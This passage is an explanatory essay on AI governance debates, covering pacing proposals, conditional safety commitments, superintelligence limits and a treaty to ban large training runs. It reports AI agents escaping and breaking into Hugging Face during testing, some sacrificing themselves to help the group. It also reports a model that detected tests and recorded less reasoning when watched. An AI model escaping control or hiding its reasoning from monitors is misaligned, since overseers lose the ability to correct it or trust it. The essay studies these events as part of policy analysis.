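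Narayanan and Kapoor describe most of their measures as useful whatever AI turns out to be. Open models are an exception, because they spread power and help defenders if AI is ordinary but would make a superintelligence harder to contain. Fist and Khan looked for similar measures for the IFP in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor see little middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development.

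### What the break-ins of 2026 changed

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to test AI on unimportant tasks before trusting it with important ones. In their example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone had told it to fetch them quickly would be shut down and redesigned immediately. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the test, before anyone had decided whether to trust them.

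The two men discussed the summer's events in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026). They write that they had paid too little attention to what can go wrong during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how unevenly AI improves, and so how quickly it could become good at hacking.

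They see the attack mainly as a failure of *control*, meaning safeguards outside the model, such as restricting what an agent can reach and monitoring what it does. They think known methods would have prevented it, and that extra money now does more good if spent on control than on alignment. They disagree with the many security professionals who blame the attack on simple negligence, because more capable agents will need control methods that nobody has developed yet. They also want lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. This position is firmer than the one in the 2025 essay, which warned that it can be hard to prove what caused a harm and that fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products.

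They even use Amodei's phrase when they call standards for how companies organise themselves "a key way to pace the frontier". They mean that companies should stop moving fast and breaking things, which may or may not slow development.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the summer's events supported their view in one respect. The agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, so society had a warning. That is a fair reading of the known cases, but any agent that hid its misbehaviour well would be missing from them. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't yet know whether companies will act on the warning, and they accept this as a test of their framework.

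### Speeding up the defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also wants better defences, but he takes the danger of superintelligence much more seriously. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), written soon after Andreessen's manifesto, he proposed "d/acc", where the d can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He would speed up technologies that protect people without putting a central authority over them, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that let readers correct misleading posts. He compares these technologies to Switzerland's mountains, which made the country hard to conquer and helped its people govern themselves locally.

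In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin said he would try liability rules first. If those were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Under his proposal, large AI chips would stop working unless international bodies approved them every week. Narayanan and Kapoor would surely call these measures extraordinary.

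Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) proposed differential technology development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. Under this approach, the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall speed. A vaccine, for example, does the most good if it is ready before the outbreak. Sandbrink and colleagues' *Differential technology development* (2022) added that a technology can also reduce risk by making a dangerous one safer or by replacing it.

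Bostrom's principle doesn't specify who should hold power, so a single world government could follow it. Buterin rejects defences that need such a government to run them. Narayanan and Kapoor would fund many of the same defences. But deliberately slowing a dangerous technology requires identifying its risks before people use it, and they doubt that anyone can do this reliably for AI. Defensive technology is also hard to separate from offensive technology, since a model that finds flaws in software can help people repair it or break into it.

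### When AI does AI research

Hospitals and factories adopt AI slowly, but an AI company can give a new model to its own researchers on the day it is ready. If the model then helps them build a better one, capabilities could get far ahead of the defences while most of the economy is still learning to use older models. There is already some sign that AI is speeding up its own development. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate, according to *Iron Makes Iron*, a blog post by an OpenAI employee. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

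"AI as Normal Technology" (2025) said that its argument would hold however fast AI methods improved, because benefits and risks come mainly from using AI in the world. This still works for the economy, but it works less well for safety now that Narayanan and Kapoor have acknowledged the risks of development and testing. If agents can do harm before their release, the speed at which companies improve them matters even when customers are slow to adopt them.

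In his note of autumn 2026, Narayanan gave a different reply, prompted by a chart from Anthropic showing how much of its AI research Claude was doing. He thinks people are too quick to conclude that handing tasks to AI will lead to an intelligence explosion, and he expects AI research to follow the same path as software development. Individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and researchers who all consult similar models may end up with similar ideas. He expects people to keep doing the work that nobody can specify as a task. He doesn't base his argument on his team's finding that agents lack creativity and judgement in open-ended research, because newer models might soon overcome those weaknesses.

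Other work supports his view of the present. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, though he wants better data and says he could be wrong. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found that companies do not systematically report how much of their research AI does, so outsiders might not learn promptly if such systems appeared.

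Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI alone will far outperform people using AI. In 2025 they predicted that it would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think chance limits how well anyone can do these things, and that skilled people are already close to the limit. They give little weight to an earlier test in which models tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, because people often donate willingly. A clear failure of either prediction would weaken the claim that people with AI tools can keep up with AI.

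Narayanan makes one large exception. He thinks human control could break down under full recursive self-improvement, with no people left in the loop, and that regulators would do better to target this than compute or superintelligence. He would accept AI doing much of the research as long as people kept enough oversight of the whole process, whereas Amodei's waiting period would apply while people were still in charge. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement arrives, so a regulator who waited until no people were left in the loop might have no clear signal to act on.

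## The case for building with safeguards and at a limited pace

Amodei wants to slow self-improvement while people still direct it because he believes that developers and governments can change how risky AI is, a view he says he formed before he founded Anthropic. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and how well governments supervise them, whereas many people talk about that chance as if it were fixed. He thinks good choices can make the risks "very small". On this view, someone who fears AI has a reason to build it carefully instead of leaving the work to others, and to slow down when the safeguards fall behind.

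### The race to the top

Anthropic sells some of the most capable models in the world while warning that such models could cause a catastrophe. Amodei justifies this with a theory he calls the race to the top, in which a careful company at the frontier shows that a safety practice is affordable and competition then pushes rivals to adopt it.

His main example is recruitment. Anthropic has hired many people who chose it because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. For example, if engineers join a developer because it lets outsiders test its models, a rival that keeps losing engineers has a business reason to allow outside tests too, whatever its managers think about the danger. Customers and journalists sometimes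 have the same effect. Anthropic also publishes its safety methods, which other companies can use, and its analyses of risk, which help the public judge the whole industry.

The evidence for this theory is mostly Amodei's own account of conversations with recruits. One public case fits it. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with nearly as much access as an employee) soon after Anthropic made the same promise in September 2026. But OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, so OpenAI had its own reasons to want outside assessors.

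Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. The leading company has the most influence over the others, but staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

### How a conditional commitment works

Developers have copied safety practices from one another, including conditional safety commitments, also known as if-then commitments. A developer promises that if its model reaches a stated level of ability, it will put a stated safeguard in place before going further. OpenAI's treatment of its model GPT-6 Astra shows the four steps.

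1. **The threshold.** The developer writes down in advance which abilities would call for stronger safeguards. For cybersecurity, the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels. A High model removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. A Critical model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.
2. **The test.** In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September it gave Astra that rating, the first time it had done so for any model.
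3. **The safeguard.** The framework requires safeguards for a High model before release. For a Critical model it requires them during development as well, since thieves could steal the model or it could do damage inside the company.
4. **What happens if the safeguard is missing.** The framework tells OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast transcript from a careers non-profit. It then began releasing Astra on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limits the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

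The Critical rating therefore changed the terms of Astra's release without preventing it. Supporters of this approach would count that as a success, because ordinary customers got a better model that was no more useful as a weapon.

The commitment is weakest at the second step. The safety testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that somebody was reading it. 80,000 Hours reports that they told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe. This undermines any claim about how Astra will behave when nobody is testing it, but not the Critical rating, which depends on what Astra is able to do.

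OpenAI also set the threshold, judged the result and decided that its safeguards were good enough. Its 2025 framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first check that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and it must disclose the change publicly. A company can hardly make a stronger commitment while its competitors make weaker ones, which is one reason supporters of pacing want a law.

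Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of if-then commitments, thinks critics expect these commitments to be too polished. Operators in most dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, follow risk assessment methods that took a long time to mature. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that AI risk research could take decades to reach that stage, so companies should publish rough commitments early and improve them, as they do with their products. He suggests judging a company by how often it revises its framework and whether it eventually settles its open questions. This was a reasonable defence of a first draft in 2024, but it is less convincing now that a company has used such a draft to decide on the release of a Critical model. A company that may revise its promises freely can also weaken them.

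### Why Amodei changed course

Until recently Amodei did not think slowing down was possible. In January 2026 he still argued that if democracies slowed down, autocracies would carry on, according to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. He also thinks the pause proposed in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time could barely act on their own or deceive anyone. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

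In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that only required transparency, such as California's SB 53, because it feared that a stricter law, written before anyone knew what the dangers would look like, would burden companies without preventing the harm. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the dangers were clear enough to justify a stricter law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he asked for a system like the one that certifies aircraft. Outside organisations would test powerful models for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse), and the government could block a release. That month Anthropic also suggested a worldwide mechanism to slow or even pause AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he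 didn't believe it was a genuine call to slow down.

Two things had changed by September. Amodei wrote that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The agents' behavior in the attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. Hundreds of the roughly 1,200 escaped agents took part, and some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. He thinks every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

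These are good reasons to fear that abilities will outrun safeguards, but they don't show that extra time would help. Amodei argues that it would, because current models show many of the faults that people worry about, which finally gives researchers something worth studying. He believes that another year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also use the time to run companies more carefully, test models for longer, and work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

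### The three steps of September

*We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes embedded evaluators as the first step. They would come from organisations such as METR and check whether a company follows the safety practices it claims. They would examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product, and report incidents. The precedent is banking, where some supervisors work alongside the staff of the banks they oversee. Evaluators come first because rivals have little reason to trust a promise to slow down if they can't check it. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.

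The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, is an obstacle because it forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce, and a court might treat a joint slowdown as such an agreement. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, says existing protections for joint research cover only part of the problem, so companies would need the government's involvement and perhaps a new exemption from Congress. Amodei proposes that companies work on voluntary standards in the meantime, because legislation is slow.

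The third step is for democratic governments to try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while accepting that compliance is hard to verify. The US would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, protect its models better against theft, and act against unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. He does not insist on the order of the steps, and expects some to be much harder than others.

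### The five principles of November

Part 2 of the essay, published on 30 November, turns the second step into an outline for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents. Earlier proposals concentrated on the moment of release, but the break-ins of 2026 happened before that.
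2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test each model. Regulators could block its release, its training or its internal use if the risk were unacceptable, under a set procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** This is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to improve its successors.
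5. **Pacing by capability.** A regulator could block a model that had passed a stated level of ability without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei gives no figures for the levels.

The fourth principle, the most original, is that a developer should wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Under a 60-day wait, a developer that finished training such a model on 1 March could not use it to write training code or plan experiments for its successor until 30 April. It could use the new model for safety research immediately, and its staff could keep using the older model for everything. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The wait keeps the cycle of models helping to build stronger models from accelerating out of control, and gives people time to study each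 model before it helps to build another.

The total delay depends on how many generations are left. Häggström assumes six more before Anthropic could no longer stop its AI, and calculates that the company's own 14-day version would add 84 days in all. By the same calculation, the proposed law would add 12 to 18 months. That estimate is generous because it assumes no other progress during each wait, and the modelling discussed below gives a much shorter delay. The rule's effect also depends on what counts as a much stronger model, since a company that improved its models in many small steps might never trigger it.

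Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks the wait is too short. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Yoon says that Amodei opposes full self-improvement but proposes rules that would let companies come dangerously close to it. Häggström objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait until its competitors have to. Anthropic would risk its lead by going first, but every company gives that reason for not slowing down.

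Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but doubts that they would constrain companies. He sees no way to write a requirement for risk reports that would stop a reluctant company from complying only on paper. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework written to comply with SB 53 and another that it keeps as its own policy. Embedded evaluators could catch some of this, but he says that companies have so far given them less than an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets. For example, in METR's November study of Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

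Amodei also addresses the worry that a new federal law might replace stricter state laws or protect companies from lawsuits. He wants the law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he says a company that obeys it should still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points.

### Why he still rejects a pause

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely.

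Only the first reason concerns feasibility, and it would no longer apply if China and everyone else agreed to stop too. Mowshowitz therefore asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. He presumes not, in which case Amodei's opposition must rest on the other two reasons. The benefits alone can't justify it, because a patient who might gain from a new drug in five years also loses if AI causes a catastrophe in four. So the case against a worldwide pause depends on the belief that safe development is possible, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei believes this.

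### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own statement on the same day. Amodei's law would allow any level of capability that a developer could make safe. OpenAI adds a limit on capability that would apply even to an AI with no faults, because something vastly beyond human understanding might also be beyond human control. A person who can't follow an adviser's reasoning has to decide whether to trust advice they can't evaluate, even if the adviser means well. Better safety methods or gains in people's own abilities could justify raising the limit.

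The statement's other principle, which is closer to Amodei's, would require developers to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI proposes measuring capability with perplexity and other tests. In an essay on 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for shared measures of progress, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

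Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The score depends on the probabilities it gave to the words that actually came. For a passage of N words,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If only two words remain in a passage and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16, and its square root is 1/4. The perplexity is the reciprocal, 4, so the model's average uncertainty equals that of a choice among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

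OpenAI calls this its closest approximation of a model's IQ. The comparison has some merit, because a model would need to follow the mathematics to reliably predict the next line of a proof. The score also falls gradually as models improve, whereas many exams become useless once every model passes them. Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick.

A limit based on how well a model predicts text would have serious problems. Two companies' scores are comparable only if they use the same text and split it into words or parts of words in the same way, and a model trained on that text will look better than it is. Later training can also make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting text. The score is also a poor way to compare AI with people. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris and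 colleagues, 2022) found that even small models of the time beat people at guessing the next piece of text, although nobody would have called those models superintelligent. Regulators would need other evidence to judge how far ahead of people a model with a given score was. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objects more broadly in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause".

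For the first threshold, OpenAI would look mainly at monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. This is a sensible place to start, but it is awkward for OpenAI because Astra wrote down much less of its reasoning when somebody was reading it.

As Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the statement does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen to one that did not. It also gives the government no particular role. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called it a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot. Amodei's outline has no capability figures either, but it proposes a waiting period in days and a regulator with the power to enforce it. OpenAI's statement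 is bolder in principle, because it accepts that a safe AI could still be too capable, but it is barely developed as a policy.

### Four ways to slow a company

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has compared methods of pacing in more detail than either company. Eli Lifland, a researcher there, weighs four of them in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026).

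- **Cap the compute used for AI research.** A company could spend only a limited amount of computing power on making its models better. The regulator would measure computing and would not have to judge how dangerous a model was.
- **Impose a waiting period.** This is Amodei's fourth principle. Lifland finds it promising but wants a longer wait.
- **Demand a safety case.** The company could pass a capability threshold only after presenting evidence that its safeguards were sufficient. Both companies' proposals of 30 November use a version of this.
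- **Delay a training run.** Anthropic did this with its next model. Other research continues in the meantime, so the Project's modelling credits it with far less delay than a waiting period.

The sharpest disagreement is between supporters of the first method, thresholds, and the third, compute caps. Amodei prefers thresholds. A threshold lets a company advance as fast as it can make its models safe, while a cap slows careful and careless companies alike. Lifland's colleagues Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield reply that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They argue that a regulator deciding case by case would end up approving dangerous models, and the companies would carry on "with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. Astra's testers could not say whether it was safe, which supports Westover and Sheffield's argument. A cap needs adjusting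 as training methods become more efficient, but a regulator can at least count chips without the model detecting the check.

Fist and Khan propose a milder policy. Once automated research passed a danger threshold, the government would give companies incentives to shift resources from the riskiest research to work that made automation safer or spread the benefits of existing AI. They are not certain, though, that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

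### A careful company still speeds up the race

Mowshowitz's main objection to the race to the top is that Anthropic pushes its rivals towards superintelligence by building ever stronger models, even as it pushes them towards better practices by behaving better than they do. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even the best current practices "woefully inadequate". He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

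Amodei can reply that OpenAI and Google were building powerful AI before Anthropic existed and would have continued without it. This is a reasonable defence of founding the company but a weaker defence of leading the field. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent from behind. If so, Anthropic could stay slightly behind the leader and keep part of its influence while speeding up AI development less. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes has, but says that at other times it has not. Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, so neither man can prove his case from the record.

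### The proposals suit the companies that wrote them

Anthropic published its outline for a law 11 days after a stock market listing that raised $81.3 billion. The timing strengthened the charge of regulatory capture. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, also claims that Amodei's associates and funders control the whole network of organisations that would do the auditing.

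That is an exaggeration, and METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed did not help a company that says it wants to slow down. But the AI safety field is small. Karnofsky, who defended if-then commitments while at a think tank, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. A law could deal with this by requiring evaluators to disclose such ties and by paying them from public funds. Dario Amodei's proposal that the government test models itself or license others to do so would be a partial solution.

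Investors did not seem to regard the essay as a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading that day, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), which cites Reuters. But one day's share price is poor evidence of anyone's motives, and investors had other things to react to. Mynavi News (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons.

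Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI thinks the essay is very good, but says the only federal bill Anthropic has backed did none of what the essay describes. He suggests a better test, which is for someone to write the strong bill Amodei outlines and see whether Anthropic publicly supports it. Amodei has said that passing such a law will be one of his top priorities, so he would have little excuse for refusing.

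### Nobody has shown that the safeguards are enough

Supporters of pacing want time to develop safety methods that don't yet exist. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz argues that AI companies don't want to hand control of the world to AI but have no worked-out plan for keeping it. He discusses an essay by Boaz Barak, who hopes people can stay in control by monitoring AI and using well-aligned systems to hold back misaligned ones. Barak says the current path will not achieve this. His plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and according to Mowshowitz, Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

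Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough, even with AI helping with the research. He thinks many years of slowdown would be needed to make the risk very small. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he concludes that a domestic law would not be enough without an international agreement. Amodei's request makes sense if alignment is a hard engineering problem on which researchers are making progress, but it makes much less sense if they still lack the basic ideas.

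The best reply is a more cautious version of Andreessen's case for learning by building. Engineers made aircraft safe by flying them, studying the failures and tightening the rules, and Amodei wants developers to do the same with AI while the failures are still small. This works only if people can recover from the failures. In June Amodei accepted that the strongest systems may one day be more like nuclear materials than aeroplanes, and need tougher rules.

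Amodei's promise to stop if Anthropic ever lost its belief in safe AI is a conditional commitment, but it is incomplete. Anthropic has not said what evidence would persuade it, who would judge that evidence, or how soon it would have to stop.

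## The case for a pause or a ban

Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. People who want a pause or a ban would reverse the burden of proof, so that developers stop until somebody shows that superintelligence can be safe. The best-known such demand in March 2023 was for a six-month delay. By November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty that might last for decades.

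### From six months to no fixed date

About a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed it, according to Nautilus. The signers wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules that independent experts would audit, and they wanted governments to impose the pause if the companies didn't quickly agree to it. Developers could keep working to make existing systems safer and more accurate. The letter gave no test for "more powerful than GPT-4", and OpenAI had kept the model's size secret, so its rivals could not have known exactly which systems the pause would cover.

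Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for far too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (*Time*, 2023), he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, and said governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that violated it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Developers do not write a model's goals line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until the model behaves well in training, and nobody can read from those numbers what it will pursue in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food but produced people who invent calorie-free sweeteners. A superintelligence whose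 goals had drifted in a similar way might use up resources that people need, or get rid of people to stop them building a rival, and it would be capable enough to succeed. Developers can practise only on systems too weak to kill everyone, so their methods have to work the first time they are used on one that is strong enough.

A common reply is that developers, unlike evolution, can examine a model during training and correct any faults they find. This helps only if they can recognise those faults. Bostrom replies instead that everyone alive today will also die if nobody builds superintelligence.

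FLI's second appeal, in October 2025, dropped the fixed period. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed, according to Scher and colleagues. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Prince Harry. Signatories also came from across the political spectrum, including Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. The statement sets no measure of consensus or public support. It also covers only superintelligence, so a person could sign it and still want companies to train stronger models below that level.

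Other proposals specify how long limits on AI should last. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a pause of about ten years, during which factories would make only chips that can run existing models but not train new ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that some authors would never allow AI beyond certain levels.

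### Three reasons, and how long each would stop AI

Campaigners for a halt often give several reasons together. One is that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Another is that even a modest chance of extinction is too much to impose on people who haven't agreed to it. Some also say that society needs time to decide what it wants from AI and to prepare for it. People can sign the same statement for different reasons, but those reasons should lead them to want halts of different lengths.

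A halt meant to allow time to solve alignment would have to last until a scientific advance that nobody can schedule. Six months would achieve little. Scher and colleagues think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they would prepare for a much longer halt and end it early if researchers succeeded. A fixed end date makes no sense on this reasoning, because the problem might still be unsolved when the date arrived. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, their argument supports only a long ban.

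The argument from consent requires less pessimism. A surgeon may perform an operation that kills one patient in ten only if the patient has agreed to it. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 per cent, and that Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. A company that builds superintelligence would expose eight billion people to that danger without giving them a chance to refuse, and most of them have no vote in the country that regulates the company.

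Governments already impose risks without asking for each person's consent. They build roads on which people die, and several keep nuclear weapons. A ban would also harm some people who have not agreed to it. A woman with an incurable disease might prefer to take the gamble on AI, and she would die if the delay lasted too long. The usual reply is that a ban, unlike extinction, can be reversed. That is true for humanity, but reversing the ban would not help her after she had died. Because some people would object to either course, consent has to mean a fair way of deciding that gives the people who bear the risk some say, rather than unanimous agreement.

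Under the argument from consent, the halt would last until the danger fell to a level that people accept in other areas, or until the public chose to run the risk. A single country could hold a referendum within a year. A worldwide decision would take much longer, and the answer might be no. The argument could therefore justify either a short pause or a very long ban, depending on what people decided.

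Even people who think extinction is unlikely have a reason to want more time. AI could still put millions out of work, help terrorists, or give a few people enormous power, and governments need years to deal with problems of that size. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from a proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. A six-month pause would have been too short for that, but a pause of a few years could be long enough. This argument supports a pause with an end date, because it gives no reason to continue once the laws and institutions are working. A slow enough version of Amodei's pacing might also give governments the time they need.

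FLI's two conditions keep these groups together because requiring scientific consensus addresses concerns about alignment and requiring public support addresses concerns about consent. The groups could still disagree about whether to restart development. If researchers solved alignment but the public still objected, signers who had worried only about alignment would have no reason to keep development stopped.

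### What the MIRI draft would prohibit

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what AI can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Their draft therefore limits the number of floating-point operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication) used in training. On their assumptions, an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 10¹⁵ of these a second during training. Sixteen H100s would therefore reach the draft's lower threshold of 10²² operations in 625,000 seconds, or about a week.

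| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Up to a week | Under two minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods | A week to two years | Two minutes to three hours |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited | More than two years | More than three hours |

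The upper limit is below the amount of computation developers were already using. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for perhaps four to six months, according to researchers interviewed by Nautilus. Even if those chips had been no faster than H100s, the total would be around 10²⁷, a thousand times the limit. Governments have set limits below existing levels before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

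The agreement would let people keep using existing models of any size but would limit further training to 10²³ operations per model. The technical body that runs the agreement could allow larger training runs for activities it judged safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

A limit on training would not work for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. The draft cites an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and its developer could train it without asking anyone. A single invention can also bring years of such savings at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed to about a seventh.

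The draft therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, on ways to spread a training run across many small sites, and on the design or manufacture of more efficient AI chips. Some of this work could continue under monitoring, but member states would have to stop the rest, including by refusing to fund, teach or publish it. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not make AI more capable in general. The obvious precedent is nuclear research, where an American law of 1946 makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even at a private company.

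### Chips, inspectors and air strikes

Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Large data centres could stay where they are under their present owners. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips and use them remotely, as customers of cloud companies already do. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, which would have to stop making them if inspectors couldn't track them. Member states could not sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement without special permission.

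An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the agreement, and either country could veto a decision. The council could order a surprise inspection only if all its members agreed, so the agreement as drafted would let either country block one at its own sites. The proposal relies on each country's intelligence services and on whistleblowers to make up for this.

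If diplomacy and sanctions failed, the treaty would allow a member state with credible evidence of a violation to sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips, or destroy them in a military strike, even in a country that had never joined. The member state would not be allowed to take territory or try to overthrow a government, and the council would review the action. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a country outside the agreement would have made no such promise. If that country had nuclear weapons, a strike on its data centres could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is meant to avoid.

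The agreement has no end date. A country could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips. The other countries could still act against it if it then tried to build superintelligence. Possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a record of success in alignment research lasting years and agreement among experts that its methods work.

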